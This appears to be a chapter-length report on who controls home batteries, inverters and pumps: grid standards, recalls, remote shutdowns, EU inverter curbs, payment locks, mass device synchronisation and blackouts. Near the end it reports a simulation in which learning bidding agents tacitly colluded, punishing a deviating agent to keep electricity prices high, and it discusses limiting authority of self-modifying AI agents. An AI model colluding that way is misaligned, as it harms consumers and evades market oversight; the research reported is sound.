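IEEE 2030.5 handles this with default controls. The utility can give each of its programmes a default setting, which applies whenever no scheduled command is active. The Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group requires a battery that loses contact to complete any scheduled command and then return to its default settings, or to other settings specified by the site's host, a tariff or a contract. If the link fails ten minutes into a one-hour limit on output, the battery keeps to the limit for the remaining 50 minutes.

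This rule keeps a brief fault from disrupting the utility's plans, but it also delays revocation. The battery, or the aggregator acting for it, must be able to store at least 24 scheduled commands. If each lasts an hour, a battery that stores them itself could follow the utility's plan for a full day after losing contact. A utility that wants to release a battery should therefore cancel the stored commands and set a suitable default before removing it from its list.

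A command with a very long duration is riskier. Devices do not send receipts for changes to their default settings, so the guide suggests that a utility that wants receipts can schedule such a command instead. If the battery then loses contact, it will keep following the command and effectively never return to its default. The utility could avoid this and still get receipts by sending a command that lasts a day and renewing it while the link works.

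On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, an attack in Poland damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, local network operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. But the farms kept generating electricity, and the national grid remained stable.

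Continuing to generate was the right default for a winter's day, although CERT Polska found that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid at the time. On a mild, sunny day with too much solar power, the same default could have been a problem, because the operators could not have told the farms to reduce their output. It is also safe only if local protection works, and in two cases the attack disabled relays that detect and isolate electrical faults.

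CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack the same month on a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 people. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment equipment. The operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers did not lose their heating. Substations at wind and solar farms, however, usually have no staff, so their default state has to remain safe until a crew can get there.

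## Control that manufacturers and lenders keep after sale

Even after a household revokes an aggregator's access to its battery, the manufacturer can still change the battery's software, send it commands or switch it off. A lender may have similar power over a device that secures a loan. Owners usually agree to this when they accept the terms of sale or open an account in the app. The terms rarely set an expiry date or list the permitted actions, so the company can change what the device does years later without asking again.

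### How the power works

A software update replaces the controller. The manufacturer signs the new software with a private key, and the battery installs any software with a valid signature. The update can change the rule that chooses the battery's actions and the manufacturer's limits in the operating envelope, such as by cutting maximum power from 5 kW to 3 kW. The signature proves who issued the software, but not that the owner wants it.

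A cloud account puts the manufacturer between the owner and the device. When a battery's owner taps "stop" in an app, the command usually goes to the manufacturer's server, which passes it on to the battery. The manufacturer can close the account, add a fee for a function or give another company access without changing the software in the battery.

A remote command makes the device act at once without changing its software. A manufacturer can also build the device to check a condition repeatedly by itself, such as whether the customer has paid this week, and to stop working if the condition isn't met.

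| Power | Protective use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Close a security hole in every pump of one model | Remove a function the owner paid for |
| Cloud account | Lock out a thief who has the owner's password | Lock out the owner in a dispute over fees |
| Remote command | Empty batteries that could catch fire | Empty healthy batteries before a storm |
| Built-in check | Stop equipment that endangers people working on the wires | Stop equipment sold outside the maker's chosen territory |
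| Payment lock | Let a household without other security borrow | Cut off a family's drinking water |

The same mechanism produces both outcomes in each row. An owner who disables the mechanism therefore also gives up its protection.

### The Powerwall recall

On 13 November 2025, Tesla recalled about 10,500 Powerwall 2 home batteries in the United States because some of their cells could overheat (US Consumer Product Safety Commission, *Tesla Recalls Powerwall 2 AC Battery Power Systems*, 2025). Tesla had received 22 reports of overheating, including six of smoke and five of fire. The incidents caused minor property damage and no injuries.

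Tesla remotely discharged the recalled batteries and left them empty until it could replace them. This worked only if a battery was online, so Tesla asked owners to check the connection. An owner who had disconnected the battery to keep Tesla out would still have had a charged battery with suspect cells.

Replacement was free, but until then owners had no storage and no backup in a power cut. Tesla said in *Electrical safety recall Powerwall 2* (2025) that it would consider compensating Australian owners for lost energy savings "on a case by case basis". Suppose a household normally stores 8 kWh of solar power a day. Each kilowatt-hour saves it A$0.30 in the evening but loses it A$0.05 in export credits, so an empty battery costs it A$2 a day, or about A$60 a month.

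Tesla and its certified installers had sold the American batteries between November 2020 and December 2022, so they had been in use for about four years on average. There were five fires among 10,500 batteries in that time, or about one per 100,000 batteries per month. Even if the average fire did A$500,000 of damage, the expected cost per battery would be A$5 a month, far less than the household loses while its battery is empty.

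That comparison probably understates the danger, because faulty cells may get worse with age and a fire can kill people, including neighbours who have no say. Tesla was right to discharge the batteries, but doing so also protected it from claims and cost the owners savings. A fixed daily payment until replacement would be fairer than case-by-case compensation, and would give the manufacturer a reason to replace the batteries quickly.

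### The Deye inverters

In November 2024, some American homeowners' solar inverters stopped working and displayed an error message with instructions to contact their dealer. The inverters came from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer that also supplies hardware and software to the American brand Sol-Ark.

Deye told the German technology site heise online that it had not controlled the inverters remotely. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, the company said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and a failed check automatically triggers a pop-up message. The company gave safety as the reason. The inverters were not certified to the American UL standards, and Deye's contracts with distributors did not allow their sale in the United States.

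Others suspected a commercial motive. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, said on 19 November that messages on the inverters had referred to exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark denied any control over Deye's actions and said the affected units were Deye-branded, not its own. Sol-Ark offered their owners equivalent inverters at a discount until the end of the year, so it stood to gain some sales from the shutdown.

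The accounts also differ on the extent of the shutdown. Deye said it affected "a few inverters", all in the United States, while BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported a wider shutdown. BornCity also wrote that only inverters without an internet connection would keep working. If so, the check depended on something outside the inverter, such as a list on Deye's server.

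By its own account, Deye built the mechanism and decided which inverters would fail the check. It is still unclear whether anyone at the company triggered it that November. The lack of certification does not by itself explain why working inverters stopped at about the same time. If the units were dangerous, their owners most needed to know, but they learned of it from an error message.

In Germany, Deye had a stronger safety argument for a similar result. It had built some small inverters for balcony solar panels without a relay, a safety switch that German grid rules require. Deye addressed this with an external relay box, and later software required the box. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, one such update installed itself even where owners had blocked an internet address in their firewall, and some systems then stopped feeding in power. Enforcing the requirement was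 reasonable, because a missing relay affects people other than the owner. But Deye could have made sure each customer had a box before sending the update.

### Europe's restrictions on inverters

Tesla and Deye acted on particular models, but European governments fear that a manufacturer, or a state that can give it orders, might act on all of the manufacturer's inverters at once. This could also affect home batteries, because an inverter connects each one to the grid and controls how much power flows.

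In April 2026 the European Commission adopted guidance that bars EU money from solar, wind and storage projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers. ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* (2026) lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The restriction covers loans from the European Investment Bank, which helped fund about a fifth of the EU's new solar capacity in 2025, according to ESS News. The Commission needed no new law because, as Euronews (2026) reported, existing financial rules let it attach security conditions to funding.

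Projects at an advanced stage had until 1 November 2026 to proceed under the old rules. Investors and the renewable energy industry asked for more time, but the Commission refused, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). For off-grid projects the restriction starts in April 2027, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026).

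Under the EU's curbs on Chinese inverters, a household that pays for its own battery may still buy one. Analysts at Wood Mackenzie estimate that the curbs affect about 14 per cent of demand. The share is much higher in some countries. In Latvia and Estonia, 70 per cent of household solar installations receive some EU support, according to Euronext's *EU curbs Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*.

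The revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed in January 2026 would go much further. The Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. Those suppliers would lose access to EU funding, public procurement and standard-setting, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). The Commission could also order companies in critical sectors to remove equipment they had bought lawfully. Member states have raised concerns about the plan, and by September a draft suggested that the EU might target individual suppliers instead of countries of origin, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). *Chinesische Wechselrichter und Batteriezellen* (2026) reported that the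 discussion in Brussels continued in late November and had extended to battery cells.

#### How strong the evidence is

The European Commission's risk assessments found that a supplier could manipulate or interrupt electricity generation and gain access to operating data. At the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/05/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said this could mean a remote shutdown and countrywide blackouts, but she gave no example of a supplier doing this. China replied that the EU had acted "without any factual evidence".

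A May 2025 Reuters report, carried by TechCentral, is more specific but poorly sourced. Two unnamed people said that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and one of them said that such devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in some batteries. Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined. Security researcher Bruce Schneier called it "a weird story" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*. An undocumented radio could let someone bypass a firewall, but it could also be a part left over from a model with mobile monitoring.

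The best public evidence concerns weak security. *60 Hurts per Second*, by the security company Bitdefender, describes flaws in the online platforms that Solarman and Deye use to manage solar plants. The platforms coordinated about 195 GW, a fifth of the world's solar output. An outsider who exploited such flaws could have misused the manufacturer's powers without its help.

There is therefore good evidence that companies can disable inverters remotely and that outsiders might be able to as well. The published evidence that a Chinese manufacturer has planned to attack a grid is much weaker. A government may reasonably act before an attack, but the weaker the evidence of intent, the more the drawbacks of acting matter.

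#### Cost and country of origin

Inverters made in the EU cost 20 to 40 per cent more than Chinese ones, according to Euronext, and add around 2 per cent to the cost of a whole system. Both figures can be right if the inverter makes up about 7 per cent of the total. On a €10,000 home system, the difference would be about €200. New Energy World cites a higher Wood Mackenzie estimate of a price increase of about 10 per cent. Many manufacturers also sell the battery and inverter as one unit, so a buyer may have to change the system's design as well as the inverter.

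In November 2026, Wood Mackenzie expected the restrictions to reduce solar and storage installations in the EU by 3 per cent between 2027 and 2030, according to *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026). The firm expected a reduction of at least 5 per cent in central and eastern Europe, where more projects depend on public money. The European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC), whose members would gain from a ban, disputes that there will be a shortage of inverters. According to Renewable Energy Industry, the ESMC puts the supply of non-Chinese inverters available to European buyers at more than 53 GW a year, close to the solar capacity the EU installed in 2025.

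The objection to judging inverters by country of origin is that attackers use whatever route is weakest. Once they are inside a plant's control system, where the inverter came from is "functionally irrelevant", according to *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (pv magazine, 2026). The article recommends better intruder detection, better logs and more information sharing.

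This is convincing for attacks by outsiders, but not for a manufacturer that acts on its own government's orders, because a firewall doesn't help against an update with a valid signature. The manufacturer's country matters in that case, and the criteria in the draft Act reflect this. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* explains that the criteria include laws that make companies report security flaws to the state in advance, and a lack of legal remedies. ESMC's *Proposed amendments to the CSA2* adds that the danger comes from the total capacity a few suppliers can reach, not from any single installation. That argument would also apply to a European or American supplier with a large enough share.

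The US communications regulator has added all "foreign-produced" inverters to its list of equipment that it considers a security risk. According to SunSpec, an inverter avoids this label only if its maker builds it in the United States with at least 65 per cent domestic components by cost, rising to 75 per cent in 2029. German and Chinese inverters both fail this test. Because the rule is based on origin, it does little to identify who can send commands to an inverter.

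It would be more direct to restrict the commands. SolarPower Europe's *European Commission publishes draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act* (2026) calls for limits on remote access and control from outside the EU, and for industry-wide security standards. SolarPower Europe represents both companies that buy Chinese inverters and companies that compete with the Chinese manufacturers. Its proposal would cost less than replacing equipment and would apply to inverters already on roofs. But someone would also have to inspect the updates, because software written abroad can contain a shutdown date even if a European company delivers it.

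### Lenders that can lock a device

Companies that sell solar equipment on instalments often build in a lock. If the customer misses a payment, the battery stops supplying power until the customer pays. The company does not have to send anyone to collect the equipment, which in a remote village may cost more than the equipment is worth.

In *Digital Collateral*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021) tested the effect of such a lock in Uganda with Fenix International, then the country's largest provider of solar home systems. Its most popular system, at 10 watts, could power lamps and a radio and charge phones. Fenix offered customers in the trial, who had already paid for their systems, a cash loan of 300,000 shillings ($81) for school fees, with a deposit of 50,000 shillings and 100 daily payments of 3,000. To get the loan, some had to let Fenix lock the system again.

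The researchers invited 27,081 customers by text message and randomly divided the 3,300 who were interested into four groups.

| Group | Terms when the customer accepted | After a missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Secured | Loan with the lock | The system locks |
| Unsecured | Loan without the lock | The system keeps working |
| Surprise | Loan with the lock, which Fenix then waived | The system keeps working |
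| Control | No offer | |

Comparisons with the surprise group separate two effects of the lock. Its members accepted the same offer as the secured group, so any difference in repayment between the two comes from the threat of losing power. The surprise and unsecured groups both kept their power, so any difference in repayment between them comes from the kind of customer who accepts a loan with a lock.

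Of the customers the call centre reached, 44 per cent took the secured loan and 51 per cent took the unsecured one. After 150 days, the secured group had repaid 70 per cent of the principal on average, and the unsecured group had repaid 57 per cent. After 200 days, 66 per cent of secured borrowers had finished paying, compared with 47 per cent of unsecured borrowers. The threat of losing power accounted for about two-thirds of the difference and selection for the rest, although the selection effect was not statistically significant.

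Fenix lost 3.7 per cent a month on the loans secured by the lock and 6.9 per cent on the unsecured ones, partly because the trial accepted riskier customers and lent them more than usual. Earlier school loans, with the lock and stricter screening, had earned 5.1 per cent a month. Gertler and colleagues estimated in the working paper that the lock raised the annual return by 38 percentage points, and revised this to 49 in the version published in 2024.

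For a household with three school-age children, the offer of a loan raised the share of those children enrolled in school from 88 to 91 per cent. Spending on school rose by 26 per cent per child. The researchers found no significant effect on the household's total borrowing or its purchases and sales of assets. These results compare households offered any of the loans with households offered none, so they mainly show the value of credit. The lock helped households only to the extent that lenders would refuse to lend without it, which is plausible given the losses on unsecured loans.

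The lock also left households without electricity. The median secured borrower had no power from the system on 50 of the first 200 days. Families chose some of those days, because they could skip a payment when they did not need light. The median interest rate was 92 per cent a year, which is high but normal for small loans in Uganda.

### Would a lock be acceptable on a drinking-water pump?

A family without electric light can go to bed early or use a torch, but a family whose water pump is locked on a quarter of days has to buy water, walk for it or drink from a dirtier source. A lock may also cut off water to people who owe nothing. If one farmer buys a pump that supplies 40 households, all of them lose their water when the farmer misses a payment. Gertler and colleagues themselves name harm to third parties as an economic reason to regulate such contracts.

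Water would probably be a more powerful threat than light, and therefore needs a gentler lock. In the researchers' model, a household that has the money makes a payment p if

λ × v ≥ p

where v is the value of the service and λ is the share of that value the lock removes. Suppose a payment is 3,000 shillings a day. If light is worth 4,000 shillings a day to the family, the lock has to remove at least 75 per cent of its value. If water is worth 12,000, removing 25 per cent is enough. A complete lock would add nothing to this family's reason to pay, but a family that could not pay would lose 12,000 shillings of value a day instead of 3,000. The model also shows more generally that a stronger lock can leave households worse off, because some of them miss payments through bad luck.

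A lender could guarantee a minimum supply of water from a pump and lock the rest. If the pump serves 200 people and each needs 20 litres a day for drinking and cooking, the minimum is 4 cubic metres a day. A pump that delivers 2 cubic metres an hour would run for two hours a day however much its owner owed, and the lock would stop only irrigation and sales. Because the first litres are the most valuable, the lender would have to lock well over a quarter of the water to remove a quarter of its value.

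Lenders can also lend without a lock. Gertler and colleagues cite a trial in rural Kenya in which a lender cut the deposit on a water tank from 25 to 4 per cent of the price. Many more households bought one, and defaults rose only modestly. The lender could still repossess a tank, which is probably easier to find and resell than a pump at the bottom of a well.

Cutting off water for debt is also politically difficult. *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements* (Coville, Galiani and colleagues, 2025) tested disconnection for non-payment with the city's water utility, and an earlier version of the study caused an outcry on social media. According to New Frame, three of the researchers replied that the utility had already planned more disconnections, but it was unclear how many would have happened without the study. The Ugandan result is good evidence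 that a lock makes people repay, but it doesn't show that a lock on drinking water is safe, because nobody in that trial risked going thirsty.

### Does an updated controller keep its authority?

A battery keeps the same certificate when its manufacturer replaces its software, so the aggregator and the network operator usually go on sending commands as if the controller were unchanged. That is harmless if the update corrects a spelling mistake in the menu, but not if it replaces a fixed rule with a learned model.

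In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that a new version of an AI agent should not inherit authority by default. They treat each version as a new party that stays in quarantine until independent evidence supports it. A ledger outside the agent's control then transfers authority to the new version. They write about agents that change their own code, which home batteries do not do, but the same reasoning fits an update from a manufacturer.

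An update activates the new version of the software and blocks the old one in a single step, so the two can never act at the same time. The new version gets only the unused part of the old version's allowance. For example, if a grant lets a battery's controller export 10.8 kWh before the next renewal, and it has exported 6 kWh when an update arrives, the updated controller may export the remaining 4.8 kWh. If the manufacturer then restores the old software, that version also gets only what is left of the original 10.8 kWh.

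The rules matter more when an agent copies itself. Suppose a farmer authorises an agent to pump 200 cubic metres a day, and it makes two improved copies of itself, one for each field. Under Zhu and Wang's scheme, the copies must divide the 200 between them rather than each receiving the full amount. If the farmer revokes the original grant, both copies lose their authority. A copy that was offline at the time loses it when it next requests permission to act.

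The scheme gave the expected result in all 32 test decisions, each run in two setups. The researchers also tried it with two existing self-modifying agents. The tests involved only software actions, and the proofs assume that every action passes through the check. The scheme only requires that the evidence come from someone the new version does not control, and does not determine whether the new version is any good. For a battery update, the requirement would rule out a test report from the manufacturer's own AI agent.

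Asking owners to approve every update would be impractical, because they would ignore the requests and security holes would stay open. An update could sensibly keep the existing authority if it changes neither the operating envelope nor the beneficiaries. For a fixed rule, an engineer can check this by comparing the old and new outputs for every reading. A learned model has to be tested on recorded data, which can miss rare cases. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez found in their simulated house that even a new prompt can greatly change how a language-model agent behaves, so a change of model or prompt should start with limited permissions and a trial period.

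### When the maker disappears

When a company goes bankrupt or loses interest in a device, its powers over the device remain. They may pass to a buyer, or nobody may be left to use them. Fenix, the lender in the Ugandan trial, now belongs to the French energy company Engie, which Fenix's customers did not choose. In a bankruptcy, an administrator can sell the keys used to sign updates and the accounts used to control thousands of batteries.

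If nobody takes over the servers, the effect depends on what the device needs them for. A refrigerator with an ordinary thermostat keeps cooling, but its remote alarms stop, which staff may notice only after a breakdown. A battery may keep following an old tariff and charge during hours that are now the most expensive. The effect is worse for a pump with a payment lock, which may need a code from the lender to start. A farmer who has paid every instalment could then lose the use of the pump because nobody is left to take payments and issue codes.

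Security also gets worse with time. Nobody repairs newly discovered flaws, and the maker's internet address may eventually expire. A stranger who buys the address will receive connections from every device that still tries to contact the maker. The stranger cannot install software without the maker's signing key, but may be able to send commands to devices that check only the address and an ordinary web certificate.

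If a lender closes, the pumps it financed could stay locked. The lender can prevent this by making the lock fail open, so that a pump unlocks permanently if it hears nothing from the lender's server for, say, 90 days. Some borrowers would then block the signal to avoid paying. The lender could instead deposit permanent unlock codes with a bank or a public body, which would release them if the lender closed.

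### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Local operation without the cloud | Closed accounts and dead servers | It can block an urgent safety command |
| Owner's consent to updates | Unwanted changes in function | Many owners will ignore security updates or accept everything |
| Split keys | One company or thief taking over the whole fleet | Emergency updates take longer |
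| Code in escrow | Abandoned devices | Someone still has to maintain the code |

Local operation is the most useful of these for an owner. The battery should charge, discharge and accept a stop command over the home network even if the manufacturer's servers have shut down. The Rossmann Group wiki, a consumer-rights site, describes local monitoring and control as a way to use Deye's inverters without the cloud. The disadvantage is that a manufacturer cannot reach batteries that are offline, as happened to Tesla in the Powerwall recall. A "discharge and stay empty" button on the battery would let owners of offline batteries act on a recall notice themselves.

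Requiring the owner's consent works best for changes that concern only the owner, such as a new subscription or a different charging strategy, and less well when other people bear the risk. No owner should be able to refuse an update that prevents fires, just as nobody should be able to override a battery's temperature limit. The manufacturer will be tempted to label every update a safety matter, so someone else, such as a product-safety authority, should be able to challenge the label afterwards.

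Split keys take away the manufacturer's power to act alone. A battery could require two valid signatures out of three before it installs an update, with the keys held by the manufacturer, a testing laboratory and a public body. If a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any one key in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

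or about 1 in 3,400. If each keyholder is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, an urgent update has to wait in 0.7 per cent of cases. Requiring all three signatures would raise that to 14 per cent. The arrangement protects against a hostile manufacturer only if the other two read the software before they sign it, which takes time and money. Remote commands to large numbers of devices need the same protection, or the manufacturer could simply send a command instead of an update.

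In a code escrow arrangement, the manufacturer deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it if the manufacturer closes or ends support. The deposit also has to include the server software. Because the devices accept only signed updates, it must contain the signing key as well, or a way for owners to install a new one. Publishing the key would let criminals sign updates, so the key should go to a successor that has agreed to maintain the devices.

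Some manufacturers publish their code from the start. Trend Micro's *Distributed Energy Generation Gateway (In)Security* examined solar equipment from five manufacturers and singled out Victron Energy because its published source code had allowed a very detailed inspection. Published code is useful while the company is still in business, but code held in escrow may go unread until it is years out of date.

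The most valuable remedy is different for each of the three example devices. For a home battery it is probably split keys, because a single bad update could reach a million homes. A vaccine refrigerator needs a thermostat that no update or account can switch off. For a pump bought on instalments, the contract should guarantee a daily minimum of water and an unlock code that still works if the lender no longer exists.

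## Many devices responding at once

A home battery can stay within every limit on its own output and still help cause a blackout, because those limits apply to one connection, while the grid has to absorb what all the batteries do together. The grid is at risk whenever enough devices react to the same thing at the same moment, even if nobody has hacked them or sent a bad command.

### From 5 kilowatts to a gigawatt

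Suppose a manufacturer or an aggregator controls 200,000 batteries that can each discharge at 5 kW:

200,000 × 5 kW = 1,000,000 kW = 1 GW

This is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If all the batteries start in the same second, the grid receives 1 GW in a single step. If their start times are spread evenly over ten minutes, the power rises by only

1,000 MW / 600 s ≈ 1.7 MW per second

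and other power stations have time to reduce their output. If the batteries switch from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW, both figures double.

Spreading out the start times slows the change in power but does not reduce the total once all the devices are running. The street transformer described earlier could accept 1.5 kW from each battery at 17:00. If each battery exported 5 kW, they would overload it however gradually they started.

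A shared price can cause the same kind of step in demand. If a tariff drops at 2 am and 200,000 batteries charge in the cheapest hours, they add 1 GW of demand at once, although each one is saving its owner money. Irrigation pumps on a night tariff do the same on a smaller scale.

A software update can cause a sudden loss of power. Suppose the batteries are discharging when an update makes each one restart, which takes five minutes. If they all install it at once, the grid loses 1 GW for five minutes. If the manufacturer spreads the installations evenly over ten hours, only one battery in 120 is restarting at any moment, and the loss is about 8 MW.

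Expiring credentials have a similar effect. With the 24-hour credentials described earlier, which the batteries renew every hour, exports stop 23 to 24 hours after the issuer's server fails. If the batteries renew at random minutes, exports fall by about 0.3 MW per second during that last hour. If they all renew exactly on the hour, they all stop in the same second. Losing a shared "still authorised" signal also stops every device at once, unless each device adds a few random minutes to its time limit.

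Refrigeration units normally switch on and off at different times. If 100,000 units each draw 1 kW when running and run a third of the time, their total demand is about 33 MW. After a long power cut they are all warm, so they all start when the power returns and together draw 100 MW.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

In 2005 and 2006, Germany introduced a rule requiring small generators on local grids, including rooftop solar systems, to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. A high frequency means that supply exceeds demand, so switching off one solar system helped slightly. At the time, solar power was a negligible part of the country's supply.

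By mid-2012 Germany had about 31 GW of solar capacity, around 70 per cent of it on low-voltage local grids, according to Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys. Döring estimated that up to 14 GW might switch off in the worst case if the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz, while the economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* gives about 9 GW. The European grid could cope with a sudden loss of 3 GW. A modest surplus of power on a sunny day could therefore have led within moments to a shortage larger than the grid could handle.

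The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006. There was much less solar power then.

New systems had to follow safer rules from January 2012, and an ordinance that July extended the change to existing ones. The best solution was for inverters to reduce output gradually as the frequency rose, like the droop control described in the first section. Some older inverters could not do this without new hardware. For these, the ordinance (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Systemstabilitätsverordnung*, 2012) lists 16 switch-off frequencies between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz and requires capacity to be spread evenly across them. If 9 GW of solar power followed this scheme, each step would remove about 560 MW, well within the 3 GW reserve. An inverter also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, to avoid switching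 on and off repeatedly.

The change was usually a new setting or a software update, but someone had to visit most sites. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, a technical forum of network operators and manufacturers, explains that remote maintenance was often possible only for systems far above 100 kW. It estimates that about 315,000 systems needed the change, which would cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system. Döring later put the number at about 400,000. Electricians could handle 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, so the work would take about three years. Systems of 10 kW or less were exempt.

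Germany had retrofitted 200,000 solar installations by August 2014, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). One group of 90,000 had missed its May deadline because the work involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

Engineers then found that wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would switch off when the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, which would make a power shortage worse. About 21,000 plants needed new settings.

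### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. The panel of 49 experts investigated the causes.

This time the problem was high voltage, not high frequency. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, a part of the current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, so the voltage rose and other plants came closer to their own disconnection limits.

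Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units by 208 MW. Net demand on local grids rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems switched off |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
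| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last cable to France disconnected |

The grid lost more than 2.5 GW in about 78 seconds. The automatic defence plans worked as designed, but their designers had prepared mainly for frequency problems.

The panel attributed the blackout to "a combination of several key factors" rather than a single root cause. Spain let the voltage on its 400 kV lines rise to 435 kV, but some generators only had to stay connected up to that level. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators had to connect other voltage-control equipment by hand and didn't have time to do it. ENTSO-E's summary of the findings, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, also lists earlier oscillations in the grid. According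 to pv magazine, the report divides responsibility among the Spanish grid operator, the generators and the regulations.

Automatic disconnections were therefore one cause among several. Some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly, without waiting for a brief spike to pass. But the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the final group disconnected, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. The evidence on rooftop systems is also incomplete. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that systems switched off as the voltage rose, but grid operators could not see or control most of them.

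Small generators had worsened an earlier disturbance in the same region. When the European grid briefly split on 24 July 2021, about 3.8 GW of small and medium-sized generation in Spain and Portugal disconnected itself, according to New Power's *Wild fire caused European 'grid split' event in July*.

Fixed protection rules, not AI, caused the disconnections under Germany's rule and in the Iberian blackout. Disconnecting at high voltage protects a generator from damage, which makes sense for its owner. The German settings were dangerous because they were identical. In Spain many settings differed, but some were too sensitive, so varying the settings helps only if they all stay within safe limits.

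### When every battery follows the same price

Most simulations suggest that batteries and electric cars on a shared hourly price will create new peaks in demand. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 18 simulations of home batteries and found that all kept the wholesale price fixed, however many batteries responded. In reality, if enough batteries charge in the cheapest hour, the price in that hour rises until it is no longer the cheapest.

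Hirth simulated German households, half of which had a battery. With fixed prices, the local grid's peak import rose by 83 per cent. When the price responded to charging, the batteries spread their charging over several hours and the peak fell by 6 per cent.

The result for electric cars is similar. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, simulated 100 households on one transformer, 50 of which had cars with price-optimised charging. Peak load rose by 260 per cent with fixed prices and by 5 per cent with responsive ones, after an adjustment for the extra electricity the cars used.

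These controllers optimise with perfect knowledge of future prices and do not learn. The reassuring results also assume that retailers correctly predict how their customers' devices will respond, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. A national price cannot protect a street where far more people own batteries than elsewhere, because charging there hardly affects the price.

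Field evidence is less reassuring. Hirth's review of home batteries includes a British experiment with 708 installations in low-income households, whose tariff was cheapest from 2 am to 5 am. Their imports from the grid peaked at 2 am, about 40 per cent higher than their evening peak before the batteries were installed. Hirth also reviewed six field studies of electric cars, five of which found a new peak. Several of these tariffs had fixed cheap hours, so the price did not rise when everyone used them. Tariffs with fixed cheap hours need staggered start times or a local limit, even if hourly prices turn out to work well.

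### What learned controllers add

Learned controllers can also make the same mistake at the same time. If 200,000 batteries use one forecasting model, and it underestimates demand on an unusually hot evening, they may all have sold too much energy by six o'clock. Suppose each battery's power typically differs from the right level by s, and the correlation between any two batteries' errors is ρ. For n batteries, the typical error of the total is

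s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If s is 1 kW and the errors are independent, most of them cancel out and the total is typically wrong by 0.45 MW. A correlation of 0.01 between errors raises this to 20 MW, and identical errors raise it to 200 MW. Testing one battery would show the same 1 kW error in all three cases.

Controllers that learn from recent prices can also make charging swing back and forth between hours. If every battery charges at 2 am and makes that hour expensive, they all move to 3 am the next day. That hour then becomes expensive, and they all move back the day after. Hirth describes this kind of oscillation as a possible result when identical batteries respond to prices announced in advance. If only a tenth of the batteries updated their schedules each day, each hour's share of the charging would stay between about 47 and 53 per cent after a week.

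#### Learning to keep prices high

Companies that compete repeatedly can keep prices high without an agreement because each expects that undercutting the others would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. Learning programs can arrive at the same behaviour by trial and error.

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four generators whose bids came from learning agents. They trained the agents for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, costs and whether the power lines could become congested. They then tested three suspicious cases more closely and forced one agent to bid for short-term profit.

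In two of the three cases, other agents punished one agent by lowering their bids for a while, which reduced its profit, and later returned to high prices. This punishment disappeared when the researchers removed the agents' memory and most of their concern for future profit, but bids often stayed high because congested lines still gave the generators market power. In the third case, market power alone seemed to explain the high prices.

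The results show that such behaviour can emerge, but not how often it would, because the researchers selected the most suspicious cases. The agents did not communicate when bidding, but parts of the training software had access to information about the whole market. Demand stayed constant within each simulation.

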